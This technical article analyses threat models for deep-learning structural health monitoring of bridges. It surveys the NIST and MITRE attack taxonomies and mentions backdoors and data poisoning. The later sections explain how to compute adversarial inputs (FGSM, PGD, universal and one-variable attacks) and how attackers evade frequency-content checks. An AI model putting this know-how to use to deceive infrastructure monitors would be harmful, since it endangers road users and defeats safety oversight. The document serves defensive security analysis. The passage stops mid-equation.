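# Security of deep-learning structural health monitoring: threat models for civil infrastructure

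## How structural health monitoring works and where deep learning enters

Structural health monitoring (SHM) means repeatedly measuring a structure, such as a bridge, dam or tunnel, and analyzing the measurements to detect damage, locate it or estimate its size. The term appeared around the late 1980s and borrows from medicine, with instruments taking the measurements and an engineer making the diagnosis. Figueiredo and Brownjohn, in *Three decades of statistical pattern recognition paradigm for SHM of bridges*, define damage as a change to the material or geometry of a bridge's components that harms its present or future performance or safety. By this definition, a bridge can be damaged long before it is in danger of falling.

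Owners still judge most bridges by periodic visual inspection. Sensors cover the time between inspections, but they produce far more data than people can read, so software sorts the data first. Some of that software now uses deep learning, which is based on neural networks, long chains of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers fit the weights to recorded examples instead of setting them by hand. Figueiredo and Brownjohn find relatively few routine applications of structural health monitoring on bridges after three decades of research, and they hold that it cannot yet give fully reliable global information on whether damage is present.

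### One measurement, from the deck to the engineer

*Data-informed simulation of temperature effects in finite element models* (Kamali, Ceravolo and Marzani, 2026) tests a damage detector on the public monitoring record of KW51, a steel railway bridge 115 metres long. The bridge has twelve accelerometers on its deck and arch. When wind or a train shakes the bridge, each accelerometer turns the movement into an electrical signal, which data-acquisition hardware samples at fixed intervals and records as a series of numbers.

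Most long-term systems still send sensor readings by cable to a computer on site or elsewhere, partly because wireless sensor nodes run on batteries and can lose their connection inside a closed bridge girder. Newer units send the readings to a cloud platform over a mobile-phone link. Fraunhofer IZFP's *Sensor-EDGE* (2026) keeps existing records, inspection results and sensor readings in one database at the structure, processes them there and sends the results to inspectors and engineers in real time.

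A few minutes of vibration measurements produce many thousands of numbers. Software reduces them to features, a handful of quantities that should change when the structure does. On KW51, the features were natural frequencies (explained below), calculated once an hour from a five-minute recording.

For KW51, the model then compared two of the frequencies with a baseline of 3,200 earlier samples, taken to represent the normal structure. It computed the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new sample is from the baseline average relative to the baseline's scatter. Kamali and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 98% of the baseline samples fell below it. Of 800 further samples from the same period, 1.88% crossed the threshold, which at one sample an hour is roughly one false alarm every two days. All 2,500 samples from late 2019 and early January 2020 also crossed it, correctly,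 because the structure had changed by then.

The change was a retrofit to correct a construction error, so the result shows that the method can detect a real structural change, but not that it can detect damage. The two frequencies were also the ones in which the modelled retrofit appeared most clearly. An operator monitoring for an unknown kind of damage would not know in advance which frequencies would show it best.

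After an alarm, somebody still has to decide whether to leave the bridge open, close it, or do something in between. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, object to fixed thresholds because damage may already have happened when the indicator crosses the threshold, and because a fixed threshold doesn't account for the cost of a late or needless warning. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state of the structure and updates it as readings arrive. It then simulates future readings and sets the warning threshold where the expected total cost is lowest. For a single choice, the rule reduces to closing the bridge when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure exceeds the cost of closing. If a collapse costs a thousand times as much as a closure, the break-even failure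 probability is 0.1%.

The same trade-off governs simpler detectors. A false negative is damage that the system reports as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy structure that it reports as damaged. A lower threshold gives fewer of the former and more of the latter. Figueiredo and Brownjohn advise keeping false negatives low where lives are at stake and false positives low where the concern is money. (How much an owner relies on the monitoring system at all also depends on the inspection rules around it.)

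### Why engineers have to infer damage

The instruments on KW51 measure acceleration, from which people infer damage. In vibration monitoring, this inference relies on stiffness, because damage can change a structure's stiffness and therefore how it vibrates.

Every structure has natural frequencies, the rates at which it goes on vibrating after a push. For a single mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, with little damping, the natural frequency is

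$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

A bridge has many natural frequencies, each with its own pattern of movement, called a mode shape. A crack or a corroded member lowers the bridge's stiffness and therefore some of these frequencies, but only slightly. Frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a 10% loss of stiffness lowers frequency by only about 5%, and a local defect usually reduces the stiffness of the whole bridge only a little.

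The frequency response function (FRF) holds more detail. It describes how strongly a structure vibrates at each frequency for a given excitation:

$$H(f) = \frac{X(f)}{F(f)}$$

where $F$ is the force that goes in and $X$ the vibration that comes out, both split into their frequencies. Plotted, the size of $H$ has peaks near the natural frequencies, and damping makes the peaks lower and broader. Comparing FRFs from cracked and uncracked bridges was already an approach to damage detection in 1994. The difficulty is $F$. In a laboratory an engineer strikes the specimen with an instrumented hammer and knows the force. On an open bridge, traffic and wind supply it and usually nobody measures it, so bridge systems commonly estimate the natural frequencies from the response alone.

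Some damage hardly changes a structure's vibration, and a better model cannot detect damage that leaves no trace in the signals. In 2008, engineers deliberately damaged the S101 Bridge in Austria over three days before its replacement. Lowering a pier by one centimetre distinctly changed the bridge's dynamic response, but cutting single prestressing tendons, the steel strands that hold the concrete in compression, gave no early indication of damage. Scour, the washing-out of soil around a pier, is one of the most common causes of bridge failure, yet it may not change the mass or stiffness of the structure itself.

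Other kinds of data shorten the inference:

- Strain gauges and optical fibres measure how far the material stretches. A gauge covers one point, while a fibre can cover its whole length at a lower resolution.
- Guided waves are ultrasonic waves that an actuator sends along a plate, pipe or rail. A defect in their path scatters them, which makes them suited to flaws too small to alter the vibration of the whole structure.
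- Images come closest to direct observation, at least for surface damage. In a laboratory test by Kang and Cha, a deep network working on video from a drone detected concrete cracks with a sensitivity of 91.9% (the share of cracks it caught) and a specificity of 97.7% (the share of sound cases it cleared).

Detecting damage means establishing that it exists somewhere in the structure. Locating it and estimating its size are harder, and each step depends on the one before. Figueiredo and Brownjohn also list identifying the type of damage, which is needed to interpret its size, and estimating the structure's remaining life.

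### Temperature and traffic

Weather changes the same features that damage does. One span of the Alamosa Canyon Bridge in the United States had a first natural frequency of 7.75 Hz at 10 a.m. and 7.42 Hz at 5:30 p.m. By the formula above, a uniform stiffness loss of about 8% would produce the same drop, but this one was associated with the time of day and the sun's heat. On the Z-24 Bridge in Switzerland, researchers attributed differences of 14 to 18% in the natural frequencies to the environment.

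Cold can raise a bridge's natural frequencies. When temperatures at the KW51 railway bridge dropped below freezing in January 2019, frost stiffened the ballast under the tracks and some of the frequencies jumped. A detector without temperature data could misclassify the jump as a structural change and raise a false alarm. It could also miss real damage, because a rise from frost can cancel a drop from lost stiffness. Traffic also changes the measurements, because vehicles add mass and shake the deck differently from hour to hour.

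Kamali and colleagues quantified the masking effect using a simulated steel truss and a year of temperatures. The detector caught damage 90% of the time only when its severity reached about 20% in the diagonal members or about 30% in the top or bottom members. They warn that these values apply only to that truss, set of frequencies and threshold. Still, seasonal temperature changes masked moderate damage even without the added variability of a real site.

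Engineers either measure temperature and subtract its effect, or collect a baseline long enough to contain the variation. Figueiredo and Brownjohn suggest a baseline of at least a year.

### Learning with and without examples of damage

Engineers train a supervised classifier on examples labelled with the correct answers. *Multiclass Anomaly Detection in Bridge Health Monitoring Data* (2026) describes one for a cable-stayed rail bridge with a main span of 480 metres. The researchers split a month of acceleration data into 10,416 one-hour pieces, plotted each as a plain image of the waveform, and sorted the images by hand into five classes, such as "normal", "missing" and "outlier". They used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation (choosing the best version of the network during training) and 10% for testing.

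During training, the network computes answers for a batch of examples, and a loss function combines the errors into one number, which is high for bad answers and near zero for good ones. The gradient measures how much the loss would rise or fall for a slight increase in each individual weight. The training software moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch, often many thousands of times. A network can become very good at its training examples by memorising their incidental details, so the test set has to be kept out of training.

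The rail-bridge network reached an accuracy of 98.28% on its test set. A simpler version reached 95.02% even though it found only 46.81% of the hours in the "noise" class. Its overall accuracy stayed high because three quarters of the data were normal and a rare class has little effect on the total. Damage is also rare, so a damage detector could miss much of it and still have high overall accuracy. The rail-bridge network itself classifies the state of the data, including sensor faults, rather than damage, so that bad recordings can be removed before anyone assesses the structure. All its examples came from one bridge in one month, so the results don't show how well it would perform in another season.

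Labelled damage data is scarce because bridges are expensive, mostly one of a kind and slow to deteriorate, and they are deliberately damaged for training data only when they are due for demolition. Z-24 and S101 are famous in the field because they are among the few bridges where this was done. Researchers fill the gap by weakening members in a computer model of a bridge and calculating the resulting frequencies. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) offers an open synthetic dataset that combines environmental variation, structural change and sensor faults, and reports that earlier benchmarks lacked this combination. The performance of a classifier trained on simulated data depends on how well the simulation matches the real bridge.

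A novelty detector doesn't need examples of damage. It learns only the baseline and raises an alarm when a signal is sufficiently unlike it. The usual deep-learning version is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a short code and rebuilds the signal from it. Jian, Stoura and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability*, train one on raw acceleration, without hand-made features. Their network produces two codes, one for the structure and one for everything else, such as traffic and wind. Part of the loss penalises differences between structural codes from the baseline period, on the assumption that only weather and load varied then. Another part penalises codes that barely vary, since otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by giving every signal the same code. A third part requires the structural code to reproduce the signal's frequency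 content.

For each new stretch of signal with structural code $\mathbf{z}$, the damage score is

$$m = (\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of the baseline codes and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ their covariance, a table of how they scatter together. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the baseline scores, so about 5% of the baseline itself lies above it by construction. A working alarm would need some further rule, such as several crossings in a row.

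Jian and colleagues note that the structure need not be sound during the baseline period, only unchanged. This makes the method practical for old bridges. However, because the detector measures departure from the baseline, it treats an existing crack or a corrupted recording in that baseline as normal. Novelty detectors have modest data needs and can detect damage and sometimes locate it, but determining its type and severity generally requires labelled examples.

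### Recent installations

Some current projects only collect data. Fraunhofer IIS's German press release *Kostengünstige Lösung zur Überwachung maroder Infrastruktur* describes tests on a 45-metre test bridge in Bautzen. Researchers ran automotive radar alongside contact sensors to collect reference data for designing later monitoring systems.

A spin-out of Technological University Dublin has fitted four sensors to the half-joints of Lifford Bridge, on the Irish border. Half-joints are load-bearing connections where corrosion can stay hidden. Goron reported for TechCentral.ie that the sensors measure corrosion, temperature, vibration and tilt, among other things, and send their data to a platform that uses machine learning. Goron does not specify the type of model or what it was trained on.

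On a bridge in Inland, Norway, a battery-capable unit sends strain readings over 4G to a cloud platform. In *Smart Sensing for Safer Bridges*, Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg (2026), who all work for the company that supplied the data, analysed eleven days of these readings from June 2026. They used Isolation Forest, a machine-learning method that doesn't involve deep learning and flags readings that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. They had no record of true anomalies to check the results against, and the number of alarms partly reflects their settings. On one channel, they set the expected share of anomalies to 0.1%, and the algorithm flagged 0.095%. When they inserted 18 artificial disturbances into each of the three channels, Isolation Forest found all 18 on one channel, 13 on another and none on the third, where it had been raising the most alarms.

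## What a threat model for a monitoring system has to state

The researchers who tried Isolation Forest on the Norwegian strain readings knew which disturbances were false because they had inserted them. An operator doesn't know which readings are false. To judge whether somebody could deceive the system, the operator first has to write down who might try and what they could access. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It covers what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender relies on.

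For a monitored bridge it has six parts:

- The asset is whatever needs protecting. Here that is chiefly the decision to inspect, restrict or close the bridge, along with the recordings, baseline, model and alarm threshold behind it.
- The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, such as a missed crack or a needless closure.
- Knowledge ranges from nothing at all to the value of every weight in the network.
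- Capability is what the attacker can change, be it a sensor's reading, a training example or a line of software.
- Access is how the attacker gets there, for example with a stolen password, a key to the sensor cabinet or a maintenance contract.
- The defender's assumptions are the things nobody plans to check, such as the honesty of the firm that trained the model.

Calling a monitoring system "secure" means little until its owner has said which attackers it should withstand, because attackers differ in access and knowledge. For example, a cleaner with the cabinet key has access but little knowledge of the system, while a researcher who has read a paper describing the model has knowledge but little access.

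### Attacks, faults, noise and modelling errors

An attack differs from a sensor fault, noise or a modelling error in that someone wants the system to give a wrong answer. A sensor fault is a broken or drifting instrument, and noise is random scatter in the readings of a working one. A modelling error is a wrong answer from correct data, such as a false alarm caused by frost. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, leaves out failures such as inaccuracy that arise without an adversary. That is reasonable for a list of attacks, but an operator looking at an odd reading doesn't yet know whether an adversary caused it.

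A sensor reading alone may not show whether an attack or an ordinary fault corrupted it. *You Make Me Tremble* (Zambrano, Palacio-Betancur et al., 2021) studies systems that damp vibrations in buildings and bridges, not monitoring models, but the simple falsifications it lists apply to any sensor signal. If $u(t)$ is the true signal, an attacker can scale it to $\alpha u(t)$, shift it to $u(t)+b$, delay it to $u(t-d)$, or replace it with random values. Ordinary faults can have similar effects. A wrong calibration factor scales a signal, a drifting zero point shifts it, a bad clock delays it, and a loose cable can reduce it to noise.

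Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. For a recording $y$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid y)}{P(\text{fault}\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid\text{attack})}{P(y\mid\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})}$$

If the attacker imitates a common fault well, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the data barely change the odds. An operator who believed that drift was a thousand times as common as tampering will still believe it, and will usually be right to blame drift. Shifting the odds requires other evidence, such as an access log, a broken seal, a calibration check or a separate instrument on the same girder.

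The distinction between sensor faults, modelling errors and attacks still matters because they need different remedies. Replacing a faulty sensor doesn't remove an attacker's access to the system. Retraining may correct a modelling error, but retraining on falsified recordings teaches the model to treat false data as correct.

An attacker can also choose the timing and direction of a disturbance, whereas faults occur at random. Zambrano and colleagues argue that most random interference with a vibration-control system would have no significant effect, because each damper's energy is small compared with the whole structure's. To cause a significant effect, an attacker would have to choose the frequencies, magnitudes and timing. By the same reasoning, a detector that copes with random sensor faults may still fail on a change designed to deceive it.

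### The 2021 threat model for structural health monitoring

In *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*, Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021) found no earlier work that dealt directly with adversarial attacks on monitoring models, and proposed their own threat model. They divide the places where an attacker could act into three domains.

Data acquisition covers the sensors and their physical security. An attacker could plant an impostor sensor, feed false inputs to a real one (sensor spoofing) or eavesdrop on it, while the system is running or while engineers are collecting the training data. Data storage covers the saved recordings and model files, which an intruder could reach physically or over a network. Model implementation covers the working model. The main concern there is an insider with trusted access, but attackers could also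 gain that access through espionage or by tricking an employee.

In storage and implementation, the main threat Champneys and colleagues name is an attacker who learns something and uses it to construct adversarial inputs, meaning data altered slightly and deliberately so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. This seems too narrow, although they add that an attacker with total access could easily bypass the safeguards. Someone who can write to the storage, not just read it, may not need a subtle input, since deleting the alarm would be enough. A usable threat model should therefore state, for each domain, whether the attacker can read, write or both.

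In Champneys and colleagues' threat model, the attacker tries to cause either of the two errors a damage detector can make. They worry more about false negatives, because unrepaired damage can worsen until the structure fails. False positives cost money in needless inspections, and repeated ones reduce confidence in the system. They expect that either kind of error, left unaddressed, would eventually make the system useless.

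They also require the altered data to look like the original. For photographs, this means that a person still sees the same object. The requirement is less clear for vibration data, because hardly anyone could spot damage in a raw signal. A plot of the frequency response function is easier to check by eye, because a trained engineer can roughly read off the natural frequencies and the damping, and would notice a badly distorted curve. How subtle the attacker has to be therefore depends on whether an engineer looks at the plots. If nobody does, even large changes will go unnoticed unless software checks for them.

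The rest of their taxonomy describes the attack itself. Let $M$ be the model and $x$ a genuine input. In an attack on a single example, the attacker looks for one altered input $x'$ that makes $M(x')$ wrong. In a universal attack, the attacker looks for a function $A$ that makes $M(A(x))$ wrong for every $x$. Such a function is usually harder to find, but an attacker who has one can apply it to a live stream of data without further work. This matters for a monitor that reassesses the bridge every hour, because altering one hour's data leaves the next hour's data genuine. In the laboratory, Champneys and colleagues found a universal attack that reversed nearly all of a small damage classifier's outputs.

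An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The two are the same if the model can only output "damaged" or "healthy". If it also identifies the damaged joint, a targeted attacker could send inspectors to an undamaged one. Champneys and colleagues also distinguish one-time attacks, which are made without querying the model, from iterative attacks, which are improved through repeated queries that increase the risk of exposure.

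### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals. Champneys and colleagues also include the training data, inputs and outputs in their definition, so a white-box attacker has access in all three domains. The white-box case mainly represents an insider, but it also fits an outsider when the developers have published the model. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

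Vassilev and colleagues place gray-box attackers between white-box and black-box attackers. A gray-box attacker might know the network's design but not its weights, or might have data resembling the training set. Champneys and colleagues define black-box access as excluding the training data, but their black-box demonstration gives the attacker training examples and their labels. In NIST's terms that is a gray-box test, so it provides less evidence about what an attacker with no data or knowledge of the model could do.

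The two works also disagree about which attacker is realistic. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Champneys and colleagues consider the white-box case more realistic for structural monitoring. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different systems they have in mind. A cloud company may sell predictions to anyone with an account, whereas a bridge monitor normally reports to its operator and a few contractors. Strangers may be unable to query the monitor, and people with access often know a good deal about how it works.

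The same point applies to query limits. Champneys and colleagues cite the argument that a cap on queries easily defeats any attack that needs many thousands of them, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. At KW51's rate of one sample an hour, 1,000 queries through the sensors would take about six weeks. An attacker connected directly to the software could finish far sooner, as could one who develops the attack on a substitute model trained on similar data and then transfers it to the real model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this transfer method as another established approach.

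Secrecy therefore has some value, which complicates certification. Champneys and colleagues expect public authorities to need guidance on guarding against companies that sell malicious or substandard monitoring systems. Requiring transparent designs would be one safeguard, but companies often have commercial reasons to keep their designs private, and transparency makes white-box attacks easier. Champneys and colleagues do not resolve this trade-off.

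An authority could examine a monitoring system's design in confidence, without anybody publishing it. Vassilev and colleagues give a reason not to rely on secrecy: researchers have repeatedly proposed defences, tested them against weak attackers and then seen stronger attacks break them. White-box analysis, which assumes a fully informed attacker, is meant to show how a system performs in the worst case. A certifier can make that assumption during testing and still tell the owner to keep the weights private.

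### What the NIST and MITRE taxonomies add

Champneys and colleagues organise their threat model around the parts of a monitoring system. Vassilev and colleagues cover all kinds of predictive models and sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

A threat model has to state the attacker's goal, which can be an integrity violation, an availability breakdown or a privacy compromise. An integrity violation makes the monitoring model produce the answers the attacker wants, whether false negatives or false positives. An availability breakdown keeps people from getting timely and reliable results, for instance during a storm, when the operator most wants them. A privacy compromise extracts the training data or the model. A bridge's vibration records may contain few personal secrets, but theft of the model still matters because it gives a black-box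 attacker white-box access.

Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities an attacker may have: query access, and control of the training data, the model, the data it receives in use, or its source code. The list also includes "label limit", a restriction that means the attacker can't choose the labels on the training examples. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data in use. They add that control of the source code can also be enough to plant a backdoor, particularly when the owner pays somebody else to train the model.

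Champneys and colleagues don't discuss backdoors, and they devote a single paragraph to data poisoning, the corruption of training or baseline data. Their threat model is therefore better suited to an attacker who arrives after the system is running than to one who helped build it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit organisation. It groups specific techniques under 16 "tactics", such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact, which follow the course of an intrusion. Several entries closely fit a monitored bridge. One describes influencing a model by gaining access to the place where sensors collect its data. Another describes a concrete aim for the false-positive attacker, which is to waste analysts' time by flooding a system with data that produces extra detections.

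The catalogue is more detailed about suppliers. It lists compromised hardware, software, datasets and ready-made models, and it mentions outside labelling services, whose labels an attacker could change. The rail-bridge researchers did their own labelling, but an owner who hires a labelling service adds that service to the threat model.

MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define "feasible" as having worked in a research or academic setting. In the 2026 catalogue, MITRE rates training-data poisoning and supply-chain compromise as realized, but physical access to the sensed environment and the insertion of a backdoor trigger only as demonstrated. These ratings cover AI in general, so the "realized" rating for poisoning is a reason to include it in a bridge's threat model, but not evidence that anyone has poisoned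 a bridge monitor.

### People who gain from a wrong diagnosis

Outsiders do attack civil infrastructure. *Updates* (2026) adds campaigns against US water utilities to MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Zambrano and colleagues describe a ransomware gang that attacked a hotel in Austria four times and disabled its electronic keys. Extortionists with no interest in bridges could still attack a bridge's monitoring system if its owner would pay to get it back.

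Other attackers already have authorized access. Zambrano and colleagues note that many control networks have no outside connection and treat everyone inside as trustworthy. They list threats that defeat this isolation: a malicious insider, an untrusted contractor, a compromised supplier and an infected USB drive. Champneys and colleagues cover the insider, but their model includes suppliers only as sellers of bad systems and as a general risk of 5G networks.

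Neither of these accounts goes far into why an owner might want the monitor to be wrong. The closing rule given earlier, with its break-even failure probability of 0.1%, offers one reason. Suppose that the owner would bear only a tenth of the cost of a collapse, with the rest falling on road users and the state. For a closure cost $C$, a collapse cost of $1000\,C$ as before and a failure probability $p$, the owner's own accounts then favour closing only when

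$$p\times 0.1\times 1000\,C > C, \qquad\text{that is, } p>1\%$$

Between 0.1% and 1%, this owner saves money by keeping open a bridge that should be closed. The one-tenth share is invented, and a real owner also has legal duties and a reputation to protect. But some gap between private and public cost is likely wherever other people would suffer most of the harm.

A contractor can have a similar motive. A firm that repaired a weld badly would prefer the defect to show up after its guarantee expires, while a firm that sells inspections gains from false alarms. Ordinary access control does little against these people because their access is legitimate. An owner who wants to hide damage can raise the alarm threshold or record the baseline after a crack has appeared, so someone else has to hold the evidence.

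### A threat model for an invented bridge

Suppose a toll company owns a 150-metre road bridge, and a public road authority can restrict traffic on it. Sixteen accelerometers send readings to a supplier's cloud platform. The supplier has trained an autoencoder on a year of baseline data and uses it to score each new hour of readings. Alarms go to the company's engineer, who can send inspectors, ban lorries or close the bridge. The engineer also reports to the authority every month, and the authority hires its own inspectors every two years.

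The defender here is the road authority, and the asset is a sound decision about traffic and repair.

| Attacker | Goal | Access and knowledge | Affected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | False positives until the company pays | Stolen password for the cloud platform; can alter incoming readings and see the scores (black-box) | Whether to close the bridge today, and whether to believe the next alarm |
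| Vandal | Disruption of any kind | Can reach sensors from the riverbank; knows nothing about the model | Whether to send a repair crew or inspectors |
| Employee of the supplier | A backdoor for later use or sale | Training data, source code and weights (white-box) | Whether to accept the model, and later any decision made while the trigger is present |
| Repair contractor | False negatives until a guarantee expires | Works on the deck with permission; knows when engineers will record a new baseline | Whether to accept the repair |
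| Sensor-maintenance firm that also sells inspections | False positives that bring in work | Calibrates the accelerometers; knows what a normal reading looks like | Whether to order an extra inspection |
| Management of the toll company | False negatives that postpone a lorry ban | Sets the threshold, approves the baseline and edits the monthly report; can demand the model's details from the supplier | Whether the authority restricts traffic |

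The authority completes the model by stating its assumptions, which are that the supplier trained the network on the recordings it received, that the sensors are where the drawings show them, that the company passes on every alarm, and that the inspectors are independent. The authority leaves out anyone who physically attacks the bridge, because that is a matter for site security.

Checking the assumptions against the table shows that the company's management could break the promise to pass on alarms, so the authority should receive them directly from the platform. That wouldn't stop the supplier's employee, who could prevent the model from raising an alarm at all. The inspection every two years is the only check that doesn't pass through the supplier or the company, and damage could grow for most of two years before the next one.

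Only the supplier's employee clearly needs to understand machine learning. The contractor and the management can act through the baseline and the threshold, and the vandal can use a hammer. Attackers have also used simple methods against other models. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing optimal changes.

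## Adversarial inputs: small changes that reverse a diagnosis

The attackers who got past the detector of fraudulent web pages altered their images by hand. An attacker who knows a network's weights can instead calculate an adversarial input, which usually requires a much smaller change. Champneys and colleagues, who proposed the threat model for structural monitoring, calculated such inputs for models that diagnose structures from vibration. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) did the same and also compared defences.

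### Calculating the change

Let $F$ be a trained classifier, $x$ a genuine input and $x'$ an altered version of it. Yang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x'} D(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x')\neq F(x)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two inputs. The attacker wants the smallest change that alters the answer.

Many methods fix the permitted size of the change in advance and look for the most harmful change within it. Zhou, Canady and colleagues, in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, take this approach with models that judge the health of simulated jet engines. With a limit on each reading, the problem becomes

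$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the list of changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest change allowed in any one reading.

Training uses the gradient to find out how each weight affects the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how each reading affects it. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), then moves every reading by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

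$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x),y)\big)$$

A gradient is only a reliable guide close to the point where someone calculated it, so one large step can miss the best change. Iterative methods take many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculate the gradient after each:

$$x_{s+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big[x_s+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x_s),y)\big)\Big]$$

If a reading has changed by more than the budget allows, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ reduces the change to the maximum allowed. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the genuine input, while projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near it. Zhou and colleagues describe PGD as much stronger than the single-step attack for the same budget.

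Yang and colleagues also use two other kinds of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a longer optimisation that balances keeping the change small against making the model give a wrong answer. AdvGAN trains a second network to generate the changes.

### How small changes add up

A linear score shows why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. Suppose that a detector adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, and together they add

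$$1{,}000\times 0.1\times 0.01 = 1.0$$

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{1{,}000}\times 0.1\times 0.01\approx 0.03$$

The attacker's shifts therefore move the score about 32 times as far as random ones do. For $n$ inputs with weights of equal size, this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. A real network is not linear, but it is nearly linear within a small enough region.

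An attacker's advantage over random noise of the same size depends on the number of inputs. Kamali and colleagues' detector for the KW51 bridge used only two natural frequencies, which makes that advantage a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, so slightly altering them would do little more harm than noise. Jian and colleagues' autoencoder reads raw acceleration, which gives an attacker far more numbers to alter. This favors using a few features with a physical meaning, although an attacker could still alter the recording from which software calculates them.

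An attacker doesn't always have to change every input either. In the linear example, an attacker limited to one input would have to move it by 10, which anybody would notice. But real models depend more on some inputs than on others. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) attacks models that classify industrial faults by changing a single variable. On one of the two datasets tested, this attack succeeded more often than the most effective gradient-based attack, which changed every variable. On a bridge, the nearest equivalent might be one compromised accelerometer, but the paper's data came from an industrial process and from steel plates.

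### What an engineer would notice

In vibration data, unlike in a photograph, whether a change is noticeable depends on what the engineer looks at. Yang and colleagues distinguish engineers who read the signal itself from engineers who first calculate a frequency response function (FRF). To escape notice, an attacker has to preserve the visible signs of damage in the signal for the first group and the peaks and valleys of the FRF for the second.

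In one of their two datasets, a car crossing a model bridge produces acceleration curves that differ so much between the healthy and damaged states that, they say, a professional can tell them apart by eye. In the other, from a laboratory structure at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the healthy and damaged signals look alike, and the difference shows only in the frequency response functions (FRFs).

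Engineers expect some noise in monitoring data, which helps an attacker hide alterations. Yang and colleagues kept their alterations 25 to 50 decibels below the signal, or about 1/18 to 1/316 of its amplitude, a range they describe as typical of noise in monitoring systems. But an alteration can be as weak as noise without being random, so the signal-to-noise ratio alone is a poor measure of how well it is hidden.

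Checking a signal's frequency content may reveal an attack that is hard to see in the raw signal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, examined signals from a faulty machine bearing after FGSM and PGD attacks had made a classifier report the bearing as normal. The altered signals still lacked the peaks near 4.2 and 8.4 kHz that normal bearings produced in that dataset, so a frequency check would have exposed the attack. Lee and colleagues then designed an attack that also distorts the frequency content so that those peaks appear. Without access to the target model, this attack reduced performance on two bearing datasets by about 13 and 19 percentage points more than existing methods did. A frequency check is therefore useful mainly against attackers who haven't prepared for it. Zhuo and colleagues likewise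 chose which variable to alter so that the result would stay hidden in the simplified plots operators use to view their data.

A structure allows a stricter test because its natural frequencies belong to the whole structure, so a real shift in one of them should appear at most of the sensors that can detect that vibration. A peak that moves at one sensor but not at its neighbours suggests a fault or tampering. Champneys et al. and Yang et al. measured similarity in other ways and did not require their altered data to pass this test.

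### Reversing every diagnosis on the Los Alamos structure

Champneys and colleagues attacked a classifier of data from the Los Alamos structure, a three-storey laboratory frame that a shaker vibrates at its base. The dataset covers 17 states. Nine count as undamaged, although some include an added mass of 1.2 kg or an 87.5% loss of stiffness in one or two columns to represent environmental and operational variation. In the eight damaged states, a bumper between the second and third storeys makes contact when the structure moves far enough. The gap ranges from 0.20 mm down to 0.05 mm, and a smaller gap represents worse damage. The benchmark is convenient, but a bridge engineer would be unlikely to consider a column undamaged after it had lost most of its stiffness.

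The original experimenters ran 50 tests in each state, each lasting about 26 seconds. Champneys and colleagues cut every test in half to obtain 1,700 examples and calculated FRFs for the base and the three storeys, which gave 1,640 numbers per example. Their classifier had one hidden layer of 16 nodes between its inputs and outputs. On 500 examples kept out of training, it identified the right state 98.60% of the time, with two false positives and no false negatives. The other errors confused one damaged state with another. (If the two halves of one test fell on opposite sides of the split, the examples were less independent than the number 500 suggests.)

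For the white-box attack, they trained a second network to alter the FRFs. It first learned to copy its input. They then connected it to the classifier and trained it to minimise

$$J = J_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,J_{\text{change}}$$

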